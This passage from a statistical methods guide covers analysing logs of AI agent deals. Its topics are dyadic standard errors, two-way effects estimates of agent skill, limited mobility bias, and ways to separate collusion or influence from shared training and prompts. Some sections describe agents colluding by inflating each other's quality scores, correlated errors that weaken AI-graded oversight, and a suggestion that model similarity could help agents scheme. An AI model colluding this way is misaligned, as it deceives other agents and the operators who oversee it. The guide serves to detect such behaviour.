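Each agent's average must be shrunk because it also contains noise from the agent's pairs. In Menzel's example of a table whose rows and columns have no effects of their own, skipping the shrinkage would triple the estimated variance. For a regression coefficient, the analyst resamples each pair's contribution to the estimating equation rather than its outcome.

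When the estimate is approximately normal, Menzel's bootstrap can be more accurate than the normal approximation, and Tabord-Meehan calls it very promising for logs with few agents. However, matching on a hidden trait can make the normal approximation fail. Suppose half of all agents write curtly and half politely, and deals are more likely when the styles match. All agents are equally active on average, so the outcomes of two pairs that share an agent are uncorrelated. But if a log contains mostly curt agents, many more pairs match, and the deal rate is well above its usual level. It can never fall equally far below that level, so its distribution is skewed however many agents there are. Menzel proves that no method can estimate the distribution reliably in all the cases between this one and one where agents differ in how active they are. His more cautious version of the bootstrap gives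 valid intervals, but they may be too wide.

When outcomes exist for only some pairs, Menzel assumes that the selection of pairs is unrelated to the agents' hidden traits. Prices exist only for the 194 pairs that made deals, and the agents in those pairs chose each other, so a bootstrap of the prices would not meet this assumption.

### Two families, however many agents

All these methods treat the pairs A01–A02 and A03–A04 as independent because they share no agent. But all four agents run on the same model. If the developer of family A updates the model halfway through the log and the new version accepts more offers from other family A agents, all 190 A–A pairs change together.

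Suppose each of the three combinations (A–A, B–B and mixed) has an independent shock with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The family gap is the average of the A–A and B–B rates minus the mixed rate, so the shocks add 0.0025 × (¼ + ¼ + 1) = 0.00375 to its variance. With no other source of error, the standard error would be 6.1 points, and a ten-point gap would not be statistically significant. Launching 4,000 agents would not reduce this standard error, because the log would still contain only one draw of each shock. For the same reason, nobody can estimate the size of the shocks from the log.

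This doesn't matter if the claim is only that these versions of A and B dealt more within their own families during this period, because the shocks are then part of what the analyst is describing. But if the claim is that AI agents generally prefer their own model family, the log provides something closer to one observation than 780. With five families, there would be five same-family combinations and ten mixed ones, and the same shocks would contribute a standard error of only 2.7 points. The spread between combinations would also indicate roughly how large the shocks are. Operators pose the same problem, because if eight operators each instructed five of the 40 agents, the number of independent units may be closer to eight than to 40.

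*Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Spatially Dependent Nodes* (Hounyo, Lin and Song, 2026) allows pairs with no unit in common to be dependent, as long as the geographic distance between the units governs that dependence. This suits countries, since neighbours may have similar shocks while distant countries do not. Agents from two model families don't have a similar range of distances, because every new agent is as close to the rest of its family as the existing ones are.

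### Choosing between permutation and robust errors

A permutation test that moves each agent's label as a unit does not need many agents. But it tests the claim that family makes no difference to any agent, and as Aronow and colleagues point out, it doesn't provide a confidence interval. Rejecting that claim does not establish that agents prefer or avoid their own family on average. In the version of the made-up log where tastes differ, suppose some agents favour their own family and others avoid it, so that the average preference is zero. The gap would then vary by about 4.0 points from log to log, but by only about 2.5 points among the shuffles, and a 5% permutation test would reject about one time in five.

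For a log with fewer than about 50 agents, or one with a few dominant hubs, a permutation test that shuffles only among agents with the same opportunities is a reasonable way to decide whether family matters. To estimate the average gap, the analyst should use dyadic-robust errors, preferably with at least 150 agents that each appear in a similar number of pairs. With fewer agents, or two families of equal size, it is safer to calculate the jackknife standard error as well and use the larger of the two with the t correction. If the permutation test rejects but the confidence interval includes zero, the log supports the claim that family matters to some agents, but not that agents prefer their own family on average. Neither method can support a claim about model families in general if the log contains only two.

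## Measuring whether strong agents pair with strong agents

The tests so far need a recorded trait, such as model family, but logs rarely record how capable an agent is. Its model is a rough guide. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the larger model got better prices, but an agent's instructions, tools and budget matter too. If the log records how each deal turned out, an analyst can estimate capability from those results and then check whether strong agents tend to deal with one another.

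### The two-way effects model

Labour economists had a similar problem with wages. A firm's average wage may be high because it pays everyone well, or because it employs people who would earn good wages anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two explanations using data on over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. Applied to deals, their model is

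Yᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Yᵢⱼ is the outcome of a deal in which agent i sells to agent j, αᵢ is the seller effect, ψⱼ is the buyer effect and εᵢⱼ is noise. αᵢ and ψⱼ describe how an agent's deals turn out, whereas the agent effects in a dyadic regression of deals describe how readily an agent makes them. The data include only deals that happened.

Sorting is the correlation between the seller effect and the buyer effect across the actual deals. Some economists instead report the share of total variance that comes from the covariance of the two effects. *A Firm Link* (2024) shows that this share can fall while the correlation rises, so the correlation is the better measure.

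An agent that both buys and sells needs a separate effect for each role, because it may be better at one than the other. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, 12 of 13 models did better as sellers than as buyers, even though some of them lost deals as sellers by holding out for more.

The outcome should be something that improves with both partners' skill. Suppose the deals in the made-up log are jobs, each with a quality score from 0 to 100. A skilled seller raises the score by working well, and a skilled buyer raises it by explaining clearly what it needs. Price is a more awkward outcome because a skilled seller raises it and a skilled buyer lowers it. If strong sellers deal with strong buyers, the correlation between the sellers' and buyers' effects on price is negative.

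### Why agents must change partners

Suppose A01's job for B01 scores 70 and A02's job for B02 scores 50. The 20-point difference could come from the sellers, the buyers or both. A third job, by A01 for B02, scores 60. If we ignore noise, B01 must be ten points better than B02 as a buyer, because A01 scored ten points more with B01. A01 must also be ten points better than A02 as a seller, because it scored ten points more with B02. The model can then predict that A02 would score 60 with B01, though the two have never worked together.

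Agents can also be compared through longer chains of deals, but not if no chain connects them. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) describes how to find a connected set. The procedure starts with one worker, adds all of that worker's employers, then adds everyone who worked for them, and continues until the set stops growing. In a log of deals, each agent counts as two members of the network, one as a seller and one as a buyer, because each role has its own effect.

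Extreme sorting can therefore go undetected. If the A and B agents sold only within their own families, the network would split in two, and nobody could tell which family was stronger. A single deal between the families would reconnect it, but the comparison would then depend entirely on that deal's outcome, which could be affected by luck.

Agents are easier to study than workers in one respect, because they can deal with several partners at once, while workers usually have one employer at a time. Bonhomme and colleagues point out that firms also borrow from several banks at once, which lets researchers estimate separate effects for each period. With enough deals, an analyst could similarly let an agent's effects change when its developer updates the model.

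### Limited mobility bias

If all 40 agents in the made-up log both buy and sell, there are 80 effects to estimate from 194 deals. The estimates will be noisy, and the noise distorts the measured sorting in a particular direction:

1. Suppose A01 worked for many buyers, so its effect is well known, but B01's other sellers worked for nobody else. B01's effect then depends on the one job that A01 did for it. If that job scored eight points too high by luck, B01's estimated effect is eight points too high.
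2. The model estimates the other sellers' effects by subtracting B01's effect from their scores. Their estimates are therefore eight points too low.
3. In their deals with B01, an overestimated buyer is matched with underestimated sellers, which looks like a strong agent dealing with weak ones.
4. If A01's job had scored eight points too low, B01 would look weak and its other sellers strong. The estimated covariance would again be too low, so good and bad luck do not cancel out.

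Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2008), in *High wage workers and low wage firms*, called this limited mobility bias and showed that it is larger when fewer workers change firms.

On average, the estimated covariance equals the true covariance plus the covariance of the errors. If the true covariance is 0.5 and the error covariance is −0.8, the estimate is −0.3, and strong agents seem to pair with weak ones when they actually tend to pair with each other. If each effect has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, the estimated correlation is −0.15 instead of 0.5. Adding more agents with equally few deals would not help. But if every pair made four times as many deals, with independent noise in each deal, the error covariance would shrink to −0.2 and the estimate would rise to 0.3.

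In a sparse log of prices, the same bias can lead to the opposite mistake of finding sorting where there is none. A strong buyer has a low price effect, so a spurious negative correlation between buyer and seller price effects looks like strong sellers dealing with strong buyers.

This bias misled economists for years. A working paper by Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2006) listed correlations of −0.27 for Austria and between −0.47 and −0.55 for Norway. Correcting for the bias moved their own German estimate only from −0.19 to −0.15, though a different choice of sample gave 0.23. Their later paper, *High wage workers match with high wage firms* (2012), found a clearly positive correlation in German social security records. Bonhomme and colleagues compare five countries. The covariance is negative in three before correction but positive in all five afterwards, when it accounts for 4% to 13%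 of the variance in wages.

A simple check is to delete deals at random and estimate the correlation again. If the estimate keeps falling as more deals are deleted, the estimate from the full log is probably too low.

### The leave-out correction

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, estimate the bias and subtract it. For the covariance, the bias is

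Σₙ Bₙσₙ²

where n runs over the deals and σₙ² is the variance of the noise in deal n. The weight Bₙ depends only on who dealt with whom, so an analyst can calculate it from the log. The noise variances are unknown, but the analyst can estimate them as follows:

1. Fit the model without deal n, and use it to predict that deal's score.
2. Multiply the deal's actual score by the difference between the actual and predicted scores. On average, the result equals σₙ², because a prediction made without the deal contains none of its noise.
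3. Multiply this by Bₙ, add up the results for all deals, and subtract the total from the estimated covariance.

If the total in the example is −0.8, subtracting it from −0.3 recovers the true covariance of 0.5. The analyst also needs to correct the two variances in a similar way before calculating a correlation. The estimate of σₙ² for a single deal is very rough and can be negative, but the errors tend to average out over many deals.

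An earlier correction by Andrews and colleagues assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. That would be a poor assumption for a log that mixes routine translations with open-ended research. In Kline and colleagues' data on Italian wages, the equal-noise correction moved the correlation from slightly negative to slightly positive for both younger and older workers. The leave-out correction gave correlations of 0.21 for younger workers and 0.27 for older ones.

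The method requires that every effect can still be estimated after removing any one deal, so the analyst must drop agents with only one deal in a role and groups linked to the rest by only one deal. This removed about half of the firms and 30% of the workers from the Italian data. It could remove even more from a log like Moltbook's, where the median agent replied to only one other agent. The result then describes the well-connected agents, who may sort differently from the rest.

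The noise must also be independent from deal to deal. If a buyer and a seller misunderstand each other in one job, they may repeat the mistake in the next. The analyst should then leave out all of the pair's deals together, which means that ten deals between the same two agents connect them to the network no more securely than one. Kline and colleagues found that leaving out only single observations overstated the variance of the firm effects in a longer panel of the Italian data.

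Even a corrected estimate can be very uncertain if only a few deals connect two large parts of the network, such as two model families. The usual confidence interval can then be too narrow, and Kline and colleagues provide an alternative. For logs too sparse to prune, *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) recommends treating the effects as random draws from a common distribution. This avoids limited mobility bias but introduces another bias by pulling every agent's estimate towards the average.

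### When the combination matters

The model assumes that a good seller adds the same number of points whoever the buyer is. Suppose instead that all agents are equally capable, but two A agents understand each other unusually well:

| Average score | A buyer | B buyer |
|---|---|---|
| A seller | 60 | 50 |
| B seller | 50 | 50 |

As before, the log has 57 A–A deals, 57 B–B deals and 80 mixed deals, and A agents sell in half of the mixed deals. An A seller does no better than a B seller when the buyer is from family B, but the best-fitting additive model makes A agents five points better than B agents, both as sellers and as buyers. The estimated correlation between seller and buyer effects is 0.175, so strong agents seem to pair with strong agents. Neither more data nor the leave-out correction would fix this estimate, because the additive model is wrong.

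Such effects may be common among language models. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series, and the tendency was strongest for Google's Gemini models.

One check is to average the difference between actual and predicted scores in each cell of the table. Actual scores average 2.1 points above the prediction in same-family deals and 2.9 points below it in mixed deals. If the pattern were additive, these averages would be near zero. A more direct check is to estimate the buyer effects twice, once from deals with A sellers and once from deals with B sellers. By these estimates, A buyers are ten points better than B buyers when dealing with A sellers and no better when dealing with B sellers.

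Noise can make two sets of effects look more different than they are. When Kline and colleagues estimated firm effects separately for older and younger workers, the correlation between the two sets was 0.54 before correcting for noise and almost 0.9 afterwards. They could still reject the hypothesis that the two sets were identical, but additivity was a fair approximation.

The model also assumes that noise does not affect who deals with whom. Agents violate this assumption if they leave a partner after one unlucky job. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a check that plots workers' wages before and after they change firms. An unusual dip just before the change suggests that bad luck caused the move. If the model is right, workers who move from one firm to another should also gain as much as workers who move the other way lose. An analyst can run both checks on agents that change partners.

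### Studies of AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a two-way effects model to deals between AI agents and used it to measure sorting. The closest experiments assign the partners. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models negotiate prices in every combination of buyer and seller, and found that the choice of seller model affected the outcome more than that of buyer model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a similarly balanced design for supply-chain contracts. These designs are good for estimating buyer and seller effects, but if every seller meets every buyer equally often, the correlation between the two effects across deals is zero by construction.

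Other experiments let agents choose partners but don't measure whether strong agents pair with each other. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marriage market in which agents proposed to and accepted one another, and reported the partners' welfare and the stability of the matches. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with a central matching procedure, which produced stable matches more often.

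Combining the two designs would avoid much of the difficulty. An analyst could measure each model's strength as a seller and as a buyer in a balanced experiment, then observe which agents deal with each other in a market where they choose their partners. The errors in the two strength measurements would be unrelated, so they would weaken the measured sorting but not reverse its sign. However, an agent with its own instructions and tools may perform quite differently from the same model in an experiment.

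### Harmless sorting and collusion

Strong agents can end up together without any coordination. In Borovičková and Shimer's model of the labour market (*Assortative Matching and Wages*, 2024), workers and firms meet at random, and sorting arises because they are selective about which matches they accept. Public reputations would make it easier for AI agents to be selective. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), high-performing agents tended to judge their own competitiveness against others' public reputations. If strong sellers and good buyers accept only each other, the weaker agents are left to deal with one another.

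Strong agents that pair with each other can look like a colluding ring in a log, because they deal mostly among themselves, turn others away and get better results than everyone else. Comparing them with the average pair would therefore flag capable agents as colluders. A fairer test is whether their deals turn out better than their seller and buyer effects predict.

But colluders can inflate their estimated effects. Suppose the ten extra points in the A–A deals come from A buyers exaggerating A sellers' scores, which misleads other buyers about whom to hire. The additive model attributes most of the exaggeration to capability and leaves only 2.1 points unexplained.

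The analyst should therefore estimate the effects without the deals inside the suspected group, then use them to predict the scores of those deals. The remaining deals show that A agents are no better than B agents, so the predicted score for an A–A deal is 50 and the full ten-point gap appears. This works only if the suspects have enough deals with outsiders. The gap doesn't prove collusion, since honest agents that understand each other unusually well would produce the same scores. To tell the two apart, the analyst could have someone outside the group regrade a sample of the A–A jobs without knowing who did them. If the work is as good as the A buyers claimed, the scores were not inflated.

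## Shared training data and other common causes

If an outside grader confirms that A buyers overrate A sellers' work, the cause may be shared mistakes rather than favouritism. A buyer tends to miss a mistake that it would have made itself, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A log of these marks would look like favouritism within a model family, even though the models had no contact and nothing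 to trade.

### A public signal

Suppose A01 and A02 sell the same product and each set a high or low price every day. They never communicate and can't see each other's prices, but both read the same public forecast of demand, which is favourable on half of all days. Each independently picks the high price with probability 0.9 after a favourable forecast and 0.1 after an unfavourable one.

On either kind of day, A01 and A02 pick the same price with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two unrelated sellers who each charged the high price half the time would agree on 50% of days. On 41% of days (the average of 81% and 1%), both A01 and A02 charge the high price, compared with 25% for unrelated sellers. Dividing the difference, 0.16, by the variance of one seller's choice, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.64.

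The correlation disappears when the analyst looks only at favourable days. On 81% of those days, both sellers charge the high price, which is exactly 0.9 × 0.9, so knowing one seller's price does not help predict the other's. The same is true of unfavourable days. The sellers still charge the same price 82% of the time on each kind of day, so the rate of agreement can be high even when there is no correlation.

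This check depends on an accurate record of the forecast. If the record is wrong on a random fifth of days, the correlation among days recorded as favourable falls only from 0.64 to 0.53.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Fifteen models answered 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and the paper analyses 2.5 million answers that agents gave before seeing anyone else's. Among agents answering the same question in the same run, errors were practically uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). Across questions, the errors of two copies of one model correlated at 0.906, and those of two different models at 0.591. The question has the same role here as the forecast, because a misleading question pushes all the agents' errors in the same direction.

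Some of the runs used different versions of the prompt. When Fortuna and Bertalanič pooled the runs and compared answers to the same question, the correlation between teammates' errors rose to as much as 0.65 for one model. An analyst who didn't know which prompt version each run used could easily have concluded that the teammates were influencing one another.

### Common causes in an agent log

Agents can share many things besides a forecast. The table lists six, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds) and the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts).

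| Common cause | How it may appear in the log | Comparison that holds it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Similar wording, numbers and timing, even on unrelated tasks | Copies of the model with no channel between them |
| Overlapping training data | The same wrong answers from different developers' models | Other pairs of models answering the same question |
| Same system prompt | Shared phrases, and changes in conduct on the day the prompt changes | Isolated agents with the same version of the prompt |
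| Same operator | Accounts that start, pause and stop together | Agents of the same operator that could not meet |
| Same task | Visits to the same pages and identical answers | Agents with the same task but no access to each other's posts |
| Same retrieved page | The same figure or error soon after the page changes | Agents that read the page but not each other's posts |

Agents with identical weights can look like a disciplined group. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six agents each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a stated probability. The agents saw one another's contributions after each round but exchanged no messages.

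Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, and 99.7% of the agents paid exactly 2 in all ten rounds. The copies also paid about 20 units each when the probability of a loss was zero and paying could only cost them money, so their steady payments are not good evidence that each agent kept paying because the others did. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 a round until the last round, when almost all of them paid nothing, and they missed the target in 98% of games. They were as likely to skip the last payment when the group needed it as when it did not, so they were probably reacting to the round number rather than carrying out a joint plan to stop paying.

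Other games showed that the agents' defaults were not completely fixed. When Huynh and colleagues put a model in a group with five scripted partners, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in payments for four of the five models, while the level of risk explained very little. With no risk of a loss, copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18 units under a neutrally worded prompt, but only 0.3 when told that only their own final cash payoff mattered. If an operator made such a change for all its agents on the same day, the log would show all their payments falling at the same time.

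On the German-language wiki, the obvious common cause is the task. According to collusion.wiki, agents usually had to look up the answers to five questions, and the first question in one series was about US tobacco prevalence in 1990. Two agents that find this figure in the same source will post the same number whether or not one has read the other's post. Because so many agents shared questions, matching correct answers provide almost no evidence of copying. Matching wrong answers are better evidence only if agents working separately rarely make the same mistake.

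### How often models make the same mistake

Language models often give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

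Kim and colleagues also ran a regression over all pairs of models. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they had the same base architecture. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they compared 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers.

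Model family is a weak control for shared training. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any extra correlation between models of the same family. Family labels can also hide a close relationship. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which a pair table would list as a mixed pair, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

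Random guessing is a poor baseline for such comparisons, because some wrong answers look plausible to almost everyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses this by estimating a separate baseline for each of the 703 pairs among 38 models, using the other 36 models' answers to the same questions.

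Suppose two models each get 40% of questions wrong, independently of each other. Both will be wrong on 25% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If two wrong answers from the other models match half the time, the two models should give the same wrong answer on 12.5% of those questions. If they actually do so on 25%, they are 12.5 points above the baseline, out of a possible 87.5, which gives a score of 0.14. Tieman and Markou's average score was also about 0.14, both for the pairs whose writing was most similar in meaning and for the least similar pairs. Tempting answers therefore explain many shared mistakes but not all of them.

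They predicted shared mistakes better with a file-compression program. Compressing two models' texts together saves more space when the texts share more patterns. The average score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs by this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. The texts came from open-ended prompts unrelated to the test questions, so an analyst could calculate such a measure separately and add it to a dyadic regression. It captures only part of what models have in common, since its association with shared mistakes was modest. The rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with a 95% interval of −0.309 to −0.122 based on the spread of estimates across ten benchmarks.

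A match is much weaker evidence of copying when the baseline rate of matching is high. Suppose two agents give the same wrong answer to ten questions, each with three wrong options, and that an agent that copies always reproduces the answer exactly. If separate agents matched a third of the time, ten matches would be about 59,000 times as likely under copying as without it. If they matched 60% of the time, as on the smaller leaderboard, the ratio would be 165. Kim and colleagues found 97% agreement between two closely related Llama models, and at that rate the ratio would be only 1.4. These calculations treat the questions as independent, so the real ratios may be lower.

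### Limits of observational data

It might seem that an analyst with enough data could separate influence from common causes by regression. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that this can fail even in a simple model of influence within a group:

y = β·ȳ + γ·z + u

Here y is an agent's price, ȳ is the average price in its group, z is 1 if the agent has a certain instruction and 0 if not, and u is noise. The coefficient β measures how much agents follow their group, and γ measures the direct effect of the instruction. Averaging both sides over the group gives

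ȳ = γ·z̄ / (1 − β)

where z̄ is the share of the group with the instruction. Suppose all A agents have an instruction that applies on busy days, and they charge $10 more on those days. They may be ignoring one another, with β = 0 and γ = 10. Or the instruction may add only $5 and mutual imitation the other $5, with β = 0.5 and γ = 5. Both versions produce the same prices, so adding more A agents or more busy days won't help. Manski calls this the reflection problem, because the group's average behaviour is a blurred reflection of its members' own.

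The analyst can learn more if the instruction is unevenly distributed. Suppose half of the A agents and a quarter of the B agents have it, and each family forms its own group. With β = 0.5 and γ = 5, imitation raises the prices of A agents without the instruction by $2.50 and those of B agents without it by $1.25. With β = 0, neither would change. The analyst can therefore detect imitation from the $1.25 difference, provided that the families do not differ in any other way that affects busy-day prices. That assumption is doubtful for two different models, so it would be better to compare separate groups of agents running on the same model. The share of instructed agents would still have to differ between groups, because equal shares would make the group averages equal.

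Manski also showed that an analyst cannot infer from data on behaviour which group each person follows, and has to know it beforehand. An interaction log may have an advantage over most data on people because it may record who could read whose messages. The wiki release, however, lacks page views.

Following individual links instead of group averages brings back the problem that Shalizi and Thomas identified, in which the effect of a hidden trait looks like influence. Comparing the two directions of a link does not reliably solve it. Some researchers had hoped it would, because if A01 reads A02's posts but A02 doesn't read A01's, influence should run only from A02 to A01, whereas one might expect a common cause to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this argument by simulating networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Everyone had a hidden trait, knew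 mostly people with similar values of it, and named one of them as a friend, preferring people near the middle of the range. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the regression still gave a larger coefficient for the supposed direction of influence. The same asymmetry could appear in a log without any influence if the agents with many readers differ systematically from the agents who read them.

Influence can also look like a common cause. In another of their simulations, people copied random neighbours, most of whom shared a trait with them. The trait had no effect on anyone's choices, but it came to predict them, and the association changed from positive to negative within a single run. If A agents mostly meet other A agents and copy their habits, an analyst may attribute those habits to training. One check is to give the same tasks to new copies of the model that have never joined the network.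 If the new copies lack those habits, the older agents probably picked them up after joining.

Frequent interaction between agents does not show that they influence each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents on Moltbook interacted often but barely adapted to one another or to feedback on their posts. The researchers think changes in what an agent wrote about came mainly from its underlying model or initial prompt.

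According to Ogburn, researchers generally cannot measure every trait that might explain why people are linked unless they have a high degree of control over data collection. Operators of AI agents may have that control because they can record each agent's model version, prompt, task and retrieved pages, but outside analysts usually have less information.

### Placebo pairs

Suppose that, in the pricing example, pairs of agents that exchanged messages agreed on 88% of days, while placebo pairs, which read the same forecast but could not communicate, agreed on 82%. The contact effect is therefore six percentage points. Unrelated sellers would be expected to agree on 50% of days, so the forecast explains the other 32 points. Using unrelated sellers as the only baseline would attribute all 38 points to messages.

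Small differences take a lot of data to detect. An analyst would need about 550 independent observations of each kind of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 88% and 82%. Observations that share an agent or a day are not independent, so the log may have to be much larger.

The placebo pairs also have to share the common cause to the same extent as the suspected pairs. If only half of them read the same forecast and the rest read unrelated ones, they would agree on 66% of days, and the estimated contact effect would be 22 points instead of six. The effect would be underestimated if some placebo pairs communicated through a channel the log doesn't cover. If half of them did, and agreed as often as the suspected pairs, placebo agreement would rise to 85% and the estimated effect would fall to three points.

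Fortuna and Bertalanič in effect ran a placebo test on teams. They compared the error of each real team with that of artificial teams, which they assembled by drawing at random from the same model's answers to the same question. No team had communicated yet, so there should have been no difference. For teams of 30, the median difference was 0.005 orders of magnitude, or about 1%. The largest was 0.076, or about 19%, for a model whose runs had used more than one version of the prompt. Members of a real team had all received the same version, but members of an artificial team had not. Even in a controlled experiment, this mismatch was enough to create a difference between teams whose members had not communicated.

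On the wiki, two agents with no recorded contact make a poor placebo pair, because they may have met on another site or read the same page without editing it. A better choice would be agents that had the same question and finished before anyone posted an answer to it. They would still need to run on the same model version as the later agents.

### Comparing a pair with itself

If the log follows the same pairs over time, the analyst can compare a pair's agreement when it is in contact with its agreement when it is not. A regression with pair fixed effects does this for all pairs at once:

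Agreeᵢⱼₜ = ηᵢⱼ + τₜ + β·Contactᵢⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

The term ηᵢⱼ accounts for everything about a pair of agents that stays the same, including their weights, training data and operators. The term τₜ accounts for whatever affects all pairs in week t, such as a public forecast. The coefficient β is then the change in agreement that accompanies contact.

Suppose 100 pairs of near-identical agents agree 90% of the time and are in contact in 80% of weeks, while 100 less similar pairs agree 70% of the time and are in contact in 20% of weeks. Contact has no effect on agreement in either group. Across all pairs, the agreement rate is 86% in weeks with contact and 74% in weeks without, a spurious gap of 12 points. The gap disappears when each pair's weeks with contact are compared with the same pair's weeks without.

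Pair effects do not control for causes that change at the same time as contact. Two agents might start messaging each other because they have just received the same question. If their agreement rose from 50% to 82% that week, the regression would attribute the whole increase to contact, even if they ignored every message. An agent may also keep using what it learned from another in weeks when they do not communicate, which makes the estimate of β too small. It is therefore safer to use only the weeks before a pair's first contact as the comparison. Pairs that are always or never in contact do not help estimate β, and the made-up log can't support this method at all because it has only one outcome for each pair.

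### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is one that the suspected communication could not have affected but the common cause probably did. Suppose the pricing agents also choose between two delivery companies, and none of their messages mention delivery. If the pairs in contact choose the same company 75% of the time and the placebo pairs 69%, the pairs in contact were probably more alike to begin with. That six-point gap is as large as the gap in prices, so there is little reason to believe the messages changed the prices. If both kinds of pair chose the same company 69% of the time, the evidence that contact affected prices would be stronger.

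Subtracting one gap from the other assumes that the common cause affects both choices equally, which is hard to verify. Tieman and Markou's results suggest some caution, since similarity between two models on one kind of task only modestly predicted shared mistakes on another. A negative control from a very different task may miss most of the common cause, so finding no gap there would prove little. A control from a similar task is more sensitive, but the messages are more likely to have affected it. For the wiki, a reasonable compromise would be to use the answers two agents gave to similar questions before either had read anything on the site, if an analyst could recover them.

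Huynh and colleagues applied similar logic in games with no risk of loss, although they changed the situation rather than the outcome. An agent that was paying to avoid a loss should stop when there is none to avoid, but four of the five models kept paying. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing in these games, but when there was any risk, it paid about the same amount regardless of how large the risk was.

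### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Since no comparison rules out every hidden cause, it helps to calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a hidden instruction raises a pair's agreement by d and affects a share p₁ of the pairs in contact and p₀ of the placebo pairs. With no contact effect at all, the gap between the two groups would be

d × (p₁ − p₀)

The placebo pairs agree 82% of the time, so if none of them has the instruction, it can raise agreement by at most 18 points. If it raised agreement by the full 18 points, it would have to affect a third of the pairs in contact to produce the six-point gap. If it raised agreement by ten points, it would have to affect 60% of them, and if it raised agreement by less than six points, it could not explain the gap on its own.

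Whether such a cause is plausible depends on what else is known about the agents. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, two models with the same company and architecture agreed on wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than two with neither in common. If prices worked the same way, pairs in contact would have to be 42 percentage points more likely to share both traits for this alone to produce the six-point gap. An analyst who has matched the placebo pairs on these traits can rule out that explanation. A slight difference in behaviour would be harder to rule out. For example, agreement would also be 88% if the agents in contact followed the forecast 93.6% of the time instead of 90%, perhaps because they ran on a newer version of the model.

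Shalizi and Thomas give a similar calculation for regressions of one agent's conduct on another's past conduct. If all relationships are linear and all variables normally distributed, a hidden trait alone produces a standardised coefficient equal to the product of three quantities: the strength of the link between the trait and past conduct, the similarity of the two agents' traits, and the strength of the link between the trait and present conduct. If the similarity is 0.5, the two links would each have to be about 0.77 to produce a coefficient of 0.30. For copies of one model, the similarity may be close to 1, and links of about 0.55 would be enough. Some combination of values can produce any coefficient, so a large coefficient does not by itself rule out a hidden trait. The analyst needs separate evidence about how strongly the trait could affect conduct.

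### When shared training helps agents coordinate

Shared training may be part of how agents coordinate, though these remedies treat it as something to remove. Two copies of a model might look for messages on the same page because each would have chosen that page itself, or they might understand a hint that other agents would miss. Agents may also cooperate more when told that their partner is similar. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help agents cooperate but also help them scheme, though they tested neither.

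Suppose contact raises agreement from 82% to 88% among pairs of the same model, but only from 70% to 72% among pairs of different models:

| | No contact | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 70% | 72% |
| Same model | 82% | 88% |

Sharing a model adds 12 points when there is no contact, and contact adds two points between different models. Together they add 18 points, four more than the sum of the separate effects, because contact adds six points between copies of the same model. A regression with only one term for contact and one for sharing a model would give a single contact effect for all pairs. If all four groups were equally large, that estimate would be four points, which is too low for copies and too high for other pairs. Adding a term for pairs that have both contact and a shared model allows the contact effect to differ between copies and other pairs.

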